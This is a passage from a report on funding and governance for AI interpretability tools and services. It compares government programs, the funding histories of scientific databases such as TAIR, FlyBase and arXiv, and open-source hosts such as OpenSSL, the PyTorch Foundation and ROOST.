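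Companies help to set the program's direction. Its list of research problems draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies, according to DARPA (2026). Their involvement could steer university researchers towards problems that occur in real systems, but also away from questions the companies would prefer not to have studied. Readers can't tell from the published list which questions were never raised.

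*DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, published by the consultancy EverGlade, reports that the program's first call for information was open only to US universities and that participants should preferably share results as open source. An unofficial listing on Granted AI shows awards of $750,000 to $3 million.

| Program | Money | What companies contribute | Who is eligible | What it mainly pays for |
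|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | $9 million, 2024–2028 | Open models | Users with a US affiliation or collaborator | Software, staff and training |
| eDIF pilot | University equipment | Open models | Selected researchers in Europe | A trial service |
| NAIRR Operations Center | $35 million over five years | Computing, credits and models | US researchers and educators | Coordination and user support |
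| Alignment Project | £27 million, including private money | Part of the funding | Drew applicants from 42 countries | Research |
| AI Forge | $750,000–$3 million per award (unofficial) | Advice on research problems | US universities | Research |

### Why public money is hard to rely on

NDIF's four-year award is longer than most of the charitable grants that maintainers live on. The Operations Center is funded for five years to run a service, so public funders can evidently pay for operation, but they more often pay for something new. NDIF's award describes creating a computing service, a software library and a training program, and it doesn't provide for running them after 2028.

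NSF's recent budgets have moved in the same direction. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that NSF's research account was about $7.2 billion in both 2024 and 2026, but within it the budget of the newest directorate, which promotes technology and partnerships with industry, grew by 46%. The combined budget of the six older research directorates fell by 16%, although Congress had said that none should fall by more than 5%. One of those six, the computing directorate, funds NDIF. The newest directorate seems to house AI Forge, since its head, Erwin Gianchandani, spoke for NSF at AI Forge's launch.

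In June 2026 NSF also cut the budgets of hundreds of existing programs by up to 30%. Eos' *NSF cuts hundreds of science program budgets* reports that unnamed sources suspect the agency wanted the money for X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion program for independent research teams. NSF's motive is uncertain, but a project that needs a few more years of upkeep is vulnerable when an agency wants money for new programs.

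Eligibility rules also exclude some researchers. A student in India or Brazil can download NNsight but can't use NDIF's GPUs without an American collaborator, and eDIF accepted only people with a European affiliation. Requiring universities to lead projects shuts out independent teams such as Decode. Governments have reason to favor their own taxpayers, but if each country builds its own pool of GPUs, each pool has fewer users, its GPUs sit idle for longer, and every experiment costs more.

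Politics is the hardest risk to plan for. President Trump requested $3.9 billion for NSF in his 2026 budget, but Congress provided $8.75 billion. He has requested about $4 billion for 2027. A House bill would provide $7 billion, a 20% cut, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The Senate's draft contains a modest increase, as McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. As of early December 2026, NSF is running on temporary funding that expires on December 11.

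Even money that Congress has approved may not reach researchers. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that NSF held back about a fifth of its main research budget over the past year. The agency stopped making grants in June 2026, according to Grant Witness (2026), which tracks federal research funding. NSF also began mass terminations of existing grants in April 2025, and Government Executive reports that the terminated grants included work on deepfake detection and other AI topics.

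AI has so far had more political support than most sciences. The White House's AI plan called for a stronger NAIRR and for the program that became AI Forge, both of which include interpretability. That support may protect NDIF, but NDIF's funding can't be predicted from overall budget figures. The House bill would cut NSF's research account by 10%, according to AAU, an association of research universities, but NSF wouldn't have to spread the cut evenly. It could leave NDIF's award alone, or withhold whatever part of the $9 million it had not yet committed.

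## What happened to scientific databases and archives when their funding changed

NDIF has until April 2028 to find funding to replace its NSF award. Several older scientific databases have already lost similar grants, some with years of notice and others with none.

| Resource | What it offers | Yearly cost | Main payers | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | 3D structures of proteins and other large biological molecules | Roughly $7 million for the American partner alone (mid-2010s) | Public funders in the US, Europe and Japan | A new team took over the American operation in 1998 |
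| TAIR | Gene records for a standard laboratory plant | $860,000 in subscriptions (first year) | NSF, then university libraries | NSF phased out its grant by 2013 |
| FlyBase | Gene records for the fruit fly | Over $2 million | US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | NIH canceled the grant in May 2025 and restored part of it by March 2026 |
| arXiv | Free research papers, mostly before journal publication | $6.7 million (fiscal 2025) | Foundations, Cornell University, US agencies and libraries | It left Cornell in July 2026 |
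| Neurodata Without Borders | A file format and software for recordings of brain activity | Over $1 million | NIH's BRAIN Initiative | Its main grant was due to end in February 2026 |

### How long databases last

*Longevity of biological databases* (Attwood, Agit and Ellis, 2015) reports what happened to 326 public biological databases over 18 years. Just over 60% were dead, 14% survived only as archives that nobody updated, and about a quarter were still active. If the rate of loss was constant, roughly 7% of the remaining databases stopped each year. Most of the survivors were important to their host institution's main work and had its core support. This doesn't prove that institutional money kept them alive, because institutions also choose to support databases that are already useful.

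Losses came faster in a study of fossil and earth science databases. For *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases*, Dowding, Dunne and colleagues (2026) searched the web in several languages and found 171 databases, of which 118 were free to use and run by researchers. They measured each database's lifespan from its first published description to its last update or article. Nearly half stopped within five years, and fewer than 15% lasted ten. The share that lasted 15 years is 5% in the paper's main text but about 15% in its abstract.

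The sample left out databases run by state museums and geological surveys, which probably have the steadiest funding. The results therefore describe projects that depend on grants and volunteers, as most interpretability tools do. The method also counts a database as lost if it is finished and nobody needs to update it. Dowding and colleagues point out that large research grants commonly last five years. That fits the timing, but researchers also change jobs or resolve their original question within about five years.

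Other studies have counted how many databases still worked on a given date. *Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions* lists 79 databases on how proteins bind to other molecules, and 26 of them were completely unavailable. *Towards a catalogue of biodiversity databases* started from an index of 600 databases. Of these, 266 were both reachable and relevant, and 139 were still being updated in 2017.

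Many active databases have little money in reserve. *Funding knowledgebases* cites a survey from the start of the millennium in which 68% of 153 databases had funding for only one to five more years. According to *CyanoCyc cyanobacterial web portal*, NSF for many years funded most databases for a single grant cycle.

### Several countries with separate budgets

The Protein Data Bank started in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York with seven structures. It now holds more than 200,000, which anyone may download and reuse. Journals generally require researchers to deposit a structure before publishing a paper about it. The archive therefore gets its contents for free and spends its money mainly on checking and distributing them.

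In 1998 a group led by Rutgers University took over the American operation of the Protein Data Bank from Brookhaven after winning a competition for the federal award, and the archive continued to operate. Since 2003, centers in the United States, Europe and Japan have run it jointly. Each center processes new structures from its own region, distributes the same files and raises its own money. If one government cut its support, new structures from that region might take longer to process, but the other centers would still have the whole archive.

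Maintaining the archive costs far less than the experiments that produced its data. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, repeating 200,000 experiments would cost $20 billion. The American center's yearly budget of roughly $7 million was less than 0.04% of that. Nobody would repeat every experiment, so replacement cost overstates the archive's value, but even one hundredth of that cost, $200 million, is far more than a year's upkeep.

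Researchers have also found new uses for old structures. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, relied heavily on the archive's curated data (Reiser, Proia and colleagues, 2026, *Recent major changes to TAIR*).

### Libraries pay, and everyone else waits a year

Curators at TAIR, The Arabidopsis Information Resource, read published papers and record their findings about the genes of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that plant biologists use as a standard laboratory plant. In 2009 the staff learned that NSF would cut their grant by 25% a year and end it in 2013.

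While NSF was withdrawing its support for curation at TAIR, it helped pay for Araport, a new portal that combined data from independent groups. Araport took most of its curated gene summaries from TAIR, according to *Sustainable funding for biocuration* (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016).

TAIR's four remaining staff set up a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and started charging for subscriptions in January 2014. They decided not to rely on donations because an earlier trial with corporate sponsors had convinced them that voluntary payments raise less money than compulsory ones and penalize the people who pay. They also decided not to charge researchers for submitting data, since TAIR's own curators entered most of it.

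The staff based each institution's price on how much its researchers used the site. Before discounts, the idea was

pᵢ = R × uᵢ / U,

where R is the revenue TAIR needs, uᵢ is the institution's use and U is everyone's use. If R were $860,000, a university with 0.5% of the use would owe $4,300. In practice, the staff sorted 685 institutions into four price tiers and gave discounts to countries and groups of universities that subscribed together.

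People who don't subscribe can see a limited number of recent pages and get the curated data for free after a year, so a subscription mainly buys early access. Since 2025, registered individuals have had 50 free units a year. Viewing a gene's page uses one unit, and downloading a file from the latest data release uses 25.

Within a year, subscriptions were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $860,000, close to TAIR's annual budget when it started in 1999. In about ten weeks of fall 2015, the site had 392,242 visits, 2% fewer than in the same weeks of 2013, before subscriptions, but visitors looked at more pages in total. The number of researchers contributing their own gene annotations rose from 97 to 123 a year. These figures come from TAIR's staff, who had an interest in showing that the model worked, but they are counts and show no collapse in use. They don't identify who was shut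 out, and only about half of the internet addresses that visited in September 2015 belonged to subscribing institutions.

Universities and governments supplied 82% of the early revenue, companies 16% and individual academics 2%. The 146 subscribing institutions paid about $3,200 on average, and the 240 individuals about $70. University libraries already have budgets for subscriptions, so a biologist whose library subscribes doesn't have to find the money. The renewal rate for academic institutions was 98%.

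TAIR had 220 institutional subscribers and 517 individual ones in August 2025. By then it had lost five of its ten corporate subscribers and one of its two national ones. Institutions supplied 61% of subscription revenue and companies 10%, according to *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024*. Phoenix took in $1.9 million and spent $2.1 million across all its projects in 2022, according to tax filings summarized in Intellispect's *Phoenix Bioinformatics Corporation*.

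TAIR's subscriptions have paid for weekly updates and a complete rewrite of its website, which took from January 2022 to May 2024. But Reiser and colleagues acknowledge that curation is slower than at the peak of NSF funding. TAIR also had no grant for its latest revision of the reference genome, so more than 100 scientists volunteered. The revision took about 30 months instead of the planned 14.

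### Appealing to users in an emergency

FlyBase is the fruit fly counterpart of TAIR, the *Arabidopsis* database. NIH's genome institute had supported it since 1992 through a grant to Harvard, and in April 2024 renewed the grant until January 2029. In May 2025 NIH canceled it along with Harvard's other grants. The FlyBase teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge also lost their money because it came through Harvard. Like the Protein Data Bank, FlyBase had teams in more than one country, but almost all its core funding came from one government.

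FlyBase's staff had no time to prepare for the end of their grant, whereas TAIR's had four years. Harvard paid its eight FlyBase employees through the summer and then laid them all off, according to FlyBase's appeal to users for donations. The American teams had raised about $150,000 by fall 2025, according to *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. That amount would have replaced the lost grant for about four weeks.

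A few large supporters made a bigger difference. Wellcome, a British charity, gave emergency money to the Cambridge team. Thom Kaufman, a professor at Indiana, contributed reserve funds, and NIH itself gave extra money to Indiana's fly stock center. In its October update, FlyBase (2025) also thanked Seemay Chou, Jed McCaleb and The Navigation Fund for a generous gift. One donor gave after reading about the layoffs in The Transmitter, though this may have been the same gift. FlyBase then had enough money for another year, but six long-standing staff members had left.

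FlyBase already collected money from laboratories, but it depended on Harvard to issue the invoices. Its managers had been told that researchers can't use US federal grants to pay optional fees, so the invoices were for a "website access fee", although FlyBase assured users that it had no plans to lock out anyone who didn't pay. The cancellation of the grant stopped this income as well.

By March 2026 the genome institute had restored funding for the American teams but not for Cambridge, whose curators add most of the new data. They now suggest an annual contribution of $250 for each fly researcher in a laboratory. Raising the full $2 million this way would take 8,000 paying researchers. That is about two from each of the more than 4,000 laboratories that FlyBase has served (The Transmitter, *Harvard University lays off fly database team*). Cambridge needs only part of that sum, but contributions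 are voluntary. One of its curators is setting up a subscription model, according to the International Society for Biocuration's *2026 Excellence in Biocuration Advanced Career Award Recipient* (2026).

FlyBase is still free and published a new release in June 2026. In a fundraising appeal, FlyBase (2026) warns that without annual contributions the database will be frozen in its current state and become less and less useful. A freeze would also affect Virtual Fly Brain, which maps the fly's nervous system and has its own money from Wellcome but gets its gene and fly stock records from FlyBase. Virtual Fly Brain's *FlyBase Funding* (2026) explains that if FlyBase stopped curating, new data would no longer reach Virtual Fly Brain by that route.

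FlyBase plans eventually to join the Alliance of Genome Resources, which combines databases on several laboratory species. The merger could reduce duplicated work, but it wouldn't by itself make FlyBase less dependent on one funder, because the NIH institute that canceled FlyBase's grant also pays for the Alliance.

### Leaving a university host

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers on arXiv, usually before a journal publishes them. arXiv has always been free to authors and readers. Libraries, universities and research laboratories can become members for $1,000 a year or more, but they get the same papers whether they pay or not.

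Voluntary support has never covered all of arXiv's costs. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2023, gifts and memberships brought in $1.27 million, or 38% of the $3.36 million arXiv spent. Cornell, its host since 2001, contributed another $891,000 in kind, mainly by covering overheads such as offices and personnel services. Even so, arXiv ran a deficit of $668,000.

Two years later, expenses had doubled to about $6.7 million and the deficit was $297,000. Cornell Tech, the university's campus in New York City, covered the shortfall. Its dean, Greg Morrisett, told Physics Today (2026) that it could not keep doing so because Cornell was tightening its budget. Morrisett also thought the link with Cornell discouraged some donors, especially in Europe and Asia, who would rather give directly to a nonprofit.

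On July 1, 2026, arXiv became an independent nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware. It has a board of eight, and its first chief executive, Penelope Lewis, started in August. Cornell and the Simons Foundation appointed the first board, and both will keep a formal role as founding members for up to five years. The separation from Cornell is not yet complete, because arXiv's New York staff still work in Cornell's offices.

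The new organization had raised enough by May to cover its expected needs for three years, and the Simons Foundation has committed support for at least five. Unlike FlyBase's staff, arXiv's leaders arranged the next few years of funding before the old arrangement ended. They also kept papers free to read and submit. arXiv receives about 24,000 new papers a month, so its 2025 budget comes to roughly $23 per new paper.

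Two other preprint servers, bioRxiv in biology and medRxiv in medicine, left Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory for a new nonprofit in 2025. Science (2026) reports that their reasons were similar. Being run by a university can work well for a small service, but once a service has nearly 30 staff and users worldwide, it becomes hard to justify funding it from a budget meant for the university's own students and researchers.

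### An archive with money and a file format without it

Neurodata Without Borders is a shared file format for recordings of brain activity, with supporting software. Researchers store many of these files in DANDI, a separate online archive. The sharp drop in funding reported in 2025 threatened Neurodata Without Borders, not DANDI.

NIH's BRAIN Initiative had given the format's team more than $1 million a year since 2021, through a grant due to end on February 28, 2026. The team had not found replacement funding when The Transmitter published *Neurophysiology data-sharing system faces funding cliff*, and it is unclear whether the team has found any since. Some smaller grants remained, including one for a new programming interface. The main grant had paid for training, fixes and support for new kinds of recordings. Oliver Rübel, one of its two leaders, expected existing files to keep working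 for a while, but without routine repairs.

DANDI appears safer. NIH's *BRAIN Data Repository Requirements* listed it in September 2026 among the archives that the BRAIN Initiative currently funds. The National Institute of Mental Health's *Data Archives for the BRAIN Initiative* sets out a plan to renew the program that supports them. *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem* gives award totals of $5.1 million to $6.8 million for three similar archives. But even a fully funded archive can become harder to use if nobody extends the data format to support new instruments.

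Part of the problem was that the format's main funder, the BRAIN Initiative, had less money to give when the format's team was looking for a new grant. The initiative's budget fell by an effective 40% in fiscal 2024 and fell again in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. One of its two sources of money, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, was due to run out after fiscal 2026.

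Funders can make such endings less abrupt. Dowding and colleagues describe an NSF program for earth science databases that gives new projects three years to build up, up to ten years of support through competitive awards of three or four years each, and three more years to wind down. A wind-down period gives maintainers time to find another host. TAIR's shrinking grant also gave it that time, though it lost most of its staff.

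### Where interpretability tools differ

Like interpretability maintainers, database keepers spend most of their money on skilled people and struggle to get grants for upkeep. One expert, for example, maintained a database of marine plankton fossils with funding in only 16 of the years since 1990. A cyberattack on Berlin's natural history museum then cut off access to the database, and copies that others had stored elsewhere are now helping to restore it. Downloaded copies protect published SAEs in the same way.

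A big difference is how quickly the work loses its value. A protein structure from 1990 is still useful, while a suite of SAEs may lose most of its users when researchers move to a newer model. Suppose a team adds one unit of value each year, and a fraction d of the existing value disappears each year:

Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)Vₜ + 1.

Over time, V settles at 1/d, which is 20 years' worth of work for a database that loses 5% a year and two years' worth for a tool that loses 50%.

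| | Database (d = 5%) | Interpretability tool (d = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Value left after two years without upkeep | 90% | 25% |
| Value a new team could rebuild from nothing in two years | 10% | 75% |
| Value left in data released a year late | 95% | 50% |

These rates are only illustrative, but they show why a funding gap affects databases and interpretability tools differently. A database can go without curators for two years and still be useful, though losing its accumulated records would be a disaster. Users of an interpretability tool would notice a gap sooner, but a new team could replace the tool faster. Funders of interpretability tools therefore have less reason than database funders to promise permanent support to a particular suite of SAEs, and more reason to keep experienced maintainers employed without interruption.

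Some interpretability work ages more slowly. Researchers and students still use GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019. The 50% rate also fits a tool tied to one generation of models better than it fits a maintained library such as TransformerLens.

TAIR's one-year delay would also be harder to copy for interpretability data. Year-old gene records are nearly as useful as new ones, so researchers who can't pay lose little, but a year-old interpretability release may cover models that researchers no longer want to study. The delay would therefore give users a stronger reason to pay and do more harm to those who couldn't. Neuronpedia could hold back only new material, because its existing data is already open.

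Interpretability infrastructure also has a smaller audience than TAIR, which more than 60,000 researchers a month were using in 2016, many at universities whose libraries could subscribe. If all 63 universities and colleges in NDIF's training consortium paid $3,200 a year, the average for TAIR's institutional subscribers, they would raise about $200,000 annually. That would pay two maintainers or rent one large GPU server, but not both. Many of these colleges might refuse to pay anything, and independent researchers have no library to subscribe for them.

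Hosting large models also costs much more per user than serving records. TAIR's early subscription revenue, which covered the curators' pay, came to about $14 a year for each monthly user. Renting NDIF's largest server at market prices would cost about $175 a year for each of the 1,200 members of its online discussion group, excluding staff. The comparison is rough because group members and monthly users are different measures, but the gap is more than tenfold.

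Serving records also costs money. AI companies' bots copied so many of TAIR's pages that the site slowed down for researchers, and the staff had to install software to block the bots. But a database that has lost its grant can usually stay online cheaply while its staff look for money. FlyBase's staff expected their remaining funds to keep the website up for about a year after the layoffs. By contrast, a shared inference service that can't pay for its GPUs has to stop running experiments as soon as it loses them.

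## Open-source foundations and fiscal sponsors

TAIR's curators and arXiv's leaders each set up a new nonprofit when their old arrangement ended. Setting up a nonprofit is a lot of legal work for a software library with one maintainer. But without a legal entity, the maintainer has to sign contracts and accept grants personally, and the project's name and online accounts belong to whoever registered them. Many projects therefore join an existing organization, which can hold their money and trademarks, sign their contracts, employ or pay their maintainers, and set rules for settling technical disputes.

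Hosts differ mainly in how they fund themselves. A fiscal sponsor keeps a percentage of what its projects raise. A scientific software charity such as NumFOCUS also takes a percentage, but it serves a single field, promotes its projects and helps them find funding. An industry association such as the Linux Foundation sells memberships to companies, and the most expensive ones include a seat on a board.

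### What hosts charge

Nearly all fiscal sponsors charge a percentage of revenue, and 71% of those that do charge between 5 and 10%, according to the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Directory facts*. The fee depends mostly on how much work the sponsor takes on. For projects that joined after June 2026, Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* lists a fee of 15% if Educopia takes full legal responsibility for a project and its employees, and 10% if it only receives grants and passes them on.

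| Host | Fee | Left from a $100,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Educopia, full responsibility | 15% of revenue | $85,000 |
| Educopia, grants only | 10% of revenue | $90,000 |
| NumFOCUS | 15% on top of direct costs | About $87,000 |
| Software Freedom Conservancy | Usually 10% | $90,000 |
| Open Source Collective | 10%, plus payment charges | Just under $90,000 |

NumFOCUS calculates its fee on what the project spends, so a $100,000 grant covers $87,000 of work and a $13,000 fee. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement* states that a 10% fee generally doesn't cover everything the Conservancy does for a project. A sponsor whose fees don't cover its work has reason to be careful about taking on small projects. Educopia accepts only projects with at least $150,000 in annual revenue, which would have ruled out TransformerLens in the year it ran on a $90,000 grant. As of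 October 2025, NumFOCUS had paused new applications while it updated its financial systems, though it may have reopened them since.

Open Source Collective has no minimum, but US tax law treats it as a business association, not a charity. Funders that require charitable status, such as SFF, probably couldn't give through it.

Sponsorship can also make a project's finances harder to see. US charities publish their accounts in an annual tax filing, but a sponsor reports its projects' money as one total, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal sponsorship is on the rise* explains. Only some projects publish their own figures, so donors to a sponsored project such as Neuronpedia depend on what its team discloses.

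### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from the memory of servers running OpenSSL. Journalists then discovered that the project received very little money.

OpenSSL already had a foundation, which Steve Marquess and others set up about five years earlier to raise money. Marquess, quoted in *economics of free software* (2014), wrote that it typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time for a codebase of more than half a million lines.

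However, donations were only a small part of the foundation's income. It also sold support contracts and consulting, and took in about €700,000 in the year before Heartbleed, according to Vinyl Cache's *Raking in the dough on Free and Open Source Software*. Customers paid for the work they needed, and nobody paid for a general review of the code. ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed* reported that Marquess wanted half a dozen full-time employees and had one.

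Publicity brought in roughly 200 donations. eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?* put the early total at $9,000, or about $45 per donation. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Cisco and Amazon each agreed to pay $300,000 over three years, according to LXer, a Linux news site. Each company's $100,000 a year was about the cost of one maintainer. The combined $700,000 a year went through a Linux Foundation program that also supported other projects.

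OpenSSL now has two organizations with separate incomes. The OpenSSL Foundation relies on sponsors, including Bloomberg, Microsoft and Mercedes-Benz, and has used their donations to hire more staff (OpenSSL Foundation, 2024). The OpenSSL Corporation has 21 staff and earned all its 2025 revenue from support contracts, with no donations (OpenSSL Corporation, 2026). It also reports that 86% of customers renewed.

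OpenSSL relies on paid staff more for reviewing code than for writing it. According to the project's own statistics, staff wrote 50% of the 4,555 code changes recorded in 2025, other companies' employees wrote 30% and individuals wrote 21%. Staff did 72% of the reviews, while individuals did only 2%. Few outsiders will check other people's code. As coding agents make it easier to submit changes, interpretability projects can expect the same problem.

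Open interpretability projects would find it harder than OpenSSL does to earn money from support contracts. Some OpenSSL customers need a version that meets a US government security standard, and the OpenSSL Corporation can sell them help with that. A company that uses TransformerLens for research has no similar deadline or legal requirement, so it has less reason to buy a support contract.

### NumPy and Astropy

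A scientific library can have millions of users and no paid staff. NumPy, which much of scientific Python depends on, came out in 2006 but didn't receive its first grant until 2017, when the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave the University of California, Berkeley $645,020 for two years of work. At $100,000 a year each, this would pay about three maintainers.

Astropy, the standard Python library for astronomy, had a similar start. In 2016, five years after the project began, Demitri Muna and other astronomers described it as almost entirely a volunteer effort and effectively unfunded, even though most astronomers used it. Contributors also got little professional credit, which matters to a young researcher who needs publications to find a job.

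Both projects have since won grants, and NumFOCUS sponsors both. Having a sponsor made it easier for them to accept money, but somebody still had to persuade a funder to pay for work that volunteers had been doing for free, which took 11 years in NumPy's case.

### The PyTorch Foundation

Most researchers use PyTorch to build and train neural networks, and TransformerLens, NNsight and SAELens all run on it. Developers at Meta controlled it until 2022, when the company moved it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the foundation's first board. All five sell chips or computing to PyTorch users, so each loses business if PyTorch works badly on its products.

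The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement* sets out the prices and voting rules that have applied since January 2026.

| Membership | Annual fee | Seats on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, for at least two years | One each |
| Gold | $150,000 | One for every three members |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | One for every ten members, up to three |
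| Associate (nonprofits) | Free | One in total, if the board allows it |

The Gold and Silver tiers each get at least one seat, even if they have too few members to meet the ratio. Companies must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which costs at least another $5,000 a year. The top fee has more than doubled from the $150,000 listed in the Linux Foundation's *Join the PyTorch Foundation*.

Suppose there are 10 Platinum members, 6 Gold and 30 Silver, and that each Silver member pays $25,000. The foundation would collect $5.15 million a year. The Linux Foundation takes 9% of the first $1 million and 6% of the rest, which comes to $339,000. If nonprofits had no seat, the board would have

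10 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 16

members, the last of them from the technical council. With one vote each, the Platinum members could approve a budget by themselves. They would need one more vote to reach the two-thirds required to change the charter, and the Linux Foundation would also have to agree.

The same rules limit this majority's power. The board may not change the code's license or decide who becomes a maintainer. It can remove PyTorch's lead maintainer only with four-fifths of the votes, so four of the 16 members could block the removal. The Linux Foundation separates technical decisions from spending in nearly all its projects, according to its *Project governance*. Companies can still influence the code by paying engineers to work on it.

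Membership fees aren't permanent income either. Members can leave, and the board is not allowed to commit more money than it has raised. The Linux Foundation has no duty to cover a shortfall. PyTorch is fairly safe because several rich companies need it, and any of them would probably rather pay $350,000 than maintain its own version.

### ROOST

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is closer to interpretability in size and purpose. It is a charity that maintains free software for finding and reviewing harmful material online. François reports in *Launching ROOST* that it launched in February 2025 with $28 million. Its founding partners include Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox and several philanthropies. François stresses that ROOST isn't a corporate membership organization, so companies can't buy board seats at a listed price.

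Discord depended on Smyte, a startup that screened content for abuse and spam. When Twitter bought Smyte in 2018, it cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* (2025). Discord then had to build its own tools.

François introduced the seven members of ROOST's first board in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*. One works at Google, and another is the president of Mozilla, a partner organization. The other five come from other nonprofits, government, investment and communications. Users did not elect the board.

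Under ROOST's *Project Roles*, the board appoints a committee that guides technical plans, and ROOST appoints each project's first maintainers. Those maintainers can choose their own successors, though ROOST may replace them for inactivity or misconduct. The role belongs to a person, not an employer, so it is clear what happens when someone changes jobs. Bertucio's *Open by Design* calls the approach "minimum viable governance", meaning ROOST adds formal rules only when a project needs them. A draft ROOST checklist requires automated tests for every change, a public record of changes and a way to report security problems.

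Most interpretability libraries could meet these standards, but they fall outside ROOST's focus on online safety. Its two main programs are a rules engine for detecting abuse and a console for human moderators, and it also helps distribute open models that detect harmful content. A linear probe that detects dangerous requests might fit, but a general library for studying activations wouldn't. Funders could instead copy ROOST's structure for interpretability. $28 million would pay 28 maintainers $100,000 a year each for ten years.

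### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025 to host shared software and standards for AI agents (models that use tools and carry out tasks). According to *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026), the AAIF started with three projects and had ten by October 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba each donated one. Its best-known project is the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside data and tools.

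The Agentic AI Foundation had 190 members in May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists eight Platinum places at $350,000 a year, all taken. Together, these eight members pay $2.8 million a year, and each has a guaranteed board seat. Gold members pay $200,000 and share board seats, while nonprofits and universities join for free and have no vote.

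On a web standards mailing list, Melvin Carvalho remarked that the Agentic AI Foundation's paid membership looked like a "pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied by pointing to the fees of two other standards bodies, which he said go mostly to administrators' salaries. Administration does cost money, but that doesn't explain why votes should depend on what a member pays. The foundation does accept projects from non-members, though, if more than half of its technical committee votes for them and the governing board agrees.

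Until recently, a project also needed wide use in production. *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026) announced an easier entry level called Sandbox. To enter, a project needs a working version, a named maintainer, and either some outside interest or a convincing reason to exist. It then has 12 months to apply for the next level, which requires production use by two unrelated organizations, six months of code contributions from at least two organizations, and a written growth plan. If it misses the deadline, the committee discusses archiving it.

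None of the Agentic AI Foundation's ten hosted projects is an interpretability tool. The foundation does want observability tools, which show what a running system is doing, so a monitor that reads an agent's activations might qualify. TransformerLens probably wouldn't, because people use it mainly for research and one person does much of the work.

Two other parts of the Linux Foundation look like better hosts. The PyTorch Foundation can support other projects from the PyTorch community. LF AI & Data hosts open-source AI software. Its entry level requires an open-source license, support from a member, neutral ownership of the project's name and accounts, and rules that let anyone contribute. The next level requires contributors from two organizations and at least 300 GitHub stars (bookmarks).

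| Host | Main obstacle for TransformerLens | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Foundation | Approval by the technical council and board | Possibly |
| LF AI & Data, entry level | Finding a member to support it | Probably |
| ROOST | It isn't an online safety tool | No |
| Agentic AI Foundation | It isn't mainly for AI agents | Probably not |
| Educopia | $150,000 minimum revenue | Not on a $90,000 grant |

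### Rules that protect users whoever pays

In 2015 Geoffrey Bilder, Jennifer Lin and Cameron Neylon proposed the Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure for shared research services, such as registries of papers. The principles cover governance, money and "insurance", which means users can carry on if an organization fails or turns against them. Organizations that adopt the principles publish a self-assessment, which nobody certifies.

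The insurance rules are the easiest for interpretability projects to follow. Code and data should have open licenses, and users should be able to download the data in practice. Neuronpedia met both conditions in 2025. Its open license would be much less useful if people had to copy 50 million explanations from the website one page at a time.

The principles require a board drawn from the people who use and contribute to the service. Companies can have seats without controlling the board. If changes to the rules need two-thirds of the votes, for example, companies with less than a third of the seats can't pass a change alone or block one that everyone else wants. OpenSSL's users have a weaker voice, through advisory committees. In February 2026, the OpenSSL Corporation (2026) announced the results of elections in which academics, programmers and large businesses chose their own representatives.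 NDIF's board of academics is also only advisory.

The financial rules are harder to meet. One is that temporary grants should pay only for temporary work, while regular income covers daily operations. Most interpretability tools fail this rule because grants pay for their bug fixes and servers. Another is that revenue should come from services, not data. TAIR breaks this rule by charging for early access to its records, though it might not have survived without those charges.

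The 2015 version also recommends a reserve that can cover 12 months of operation. If an organization saves a fraction s of its income and spends the rest, it needs

(1 − s)/s

years to save one year's spending. At 10%, that takes nine years. Few grants last so long, and many funders would object to paying for savings, so a reserve usually needs a separate gift. TransformerLens would need about $100,000 and Neuronpedia about $250,000 at its 2024 budget.

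Finally, every organization should have a "living will", a plan for closing down or handing its work to someone else. It could specify who gets the domain name and passwords, how much notice users receive, and where the data will go. The plan takes very little effort to write while the maintainers are still there.

### What a fork can save

A software library is easy to fork, meaning that users can copy it and continue developing it without the people who run it. Anyone can copy TransformerLens with its full history in a few minutes, change it and publish the result. If a foundation held the trademark, the new version would need a different name, but existing scripts could still run. ROOST describes the ability to fork as a real check on its own control, because contributors can leave with the code if ROOST stops serving them.

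A fork still needs a maintainer, so if TransformerLens stopped because nobody would pay $100,000 a year for one, a fork would need the same funding. The right to fork therefore protects users well against a maintainer's bad decisions but much less against a shortage of money.

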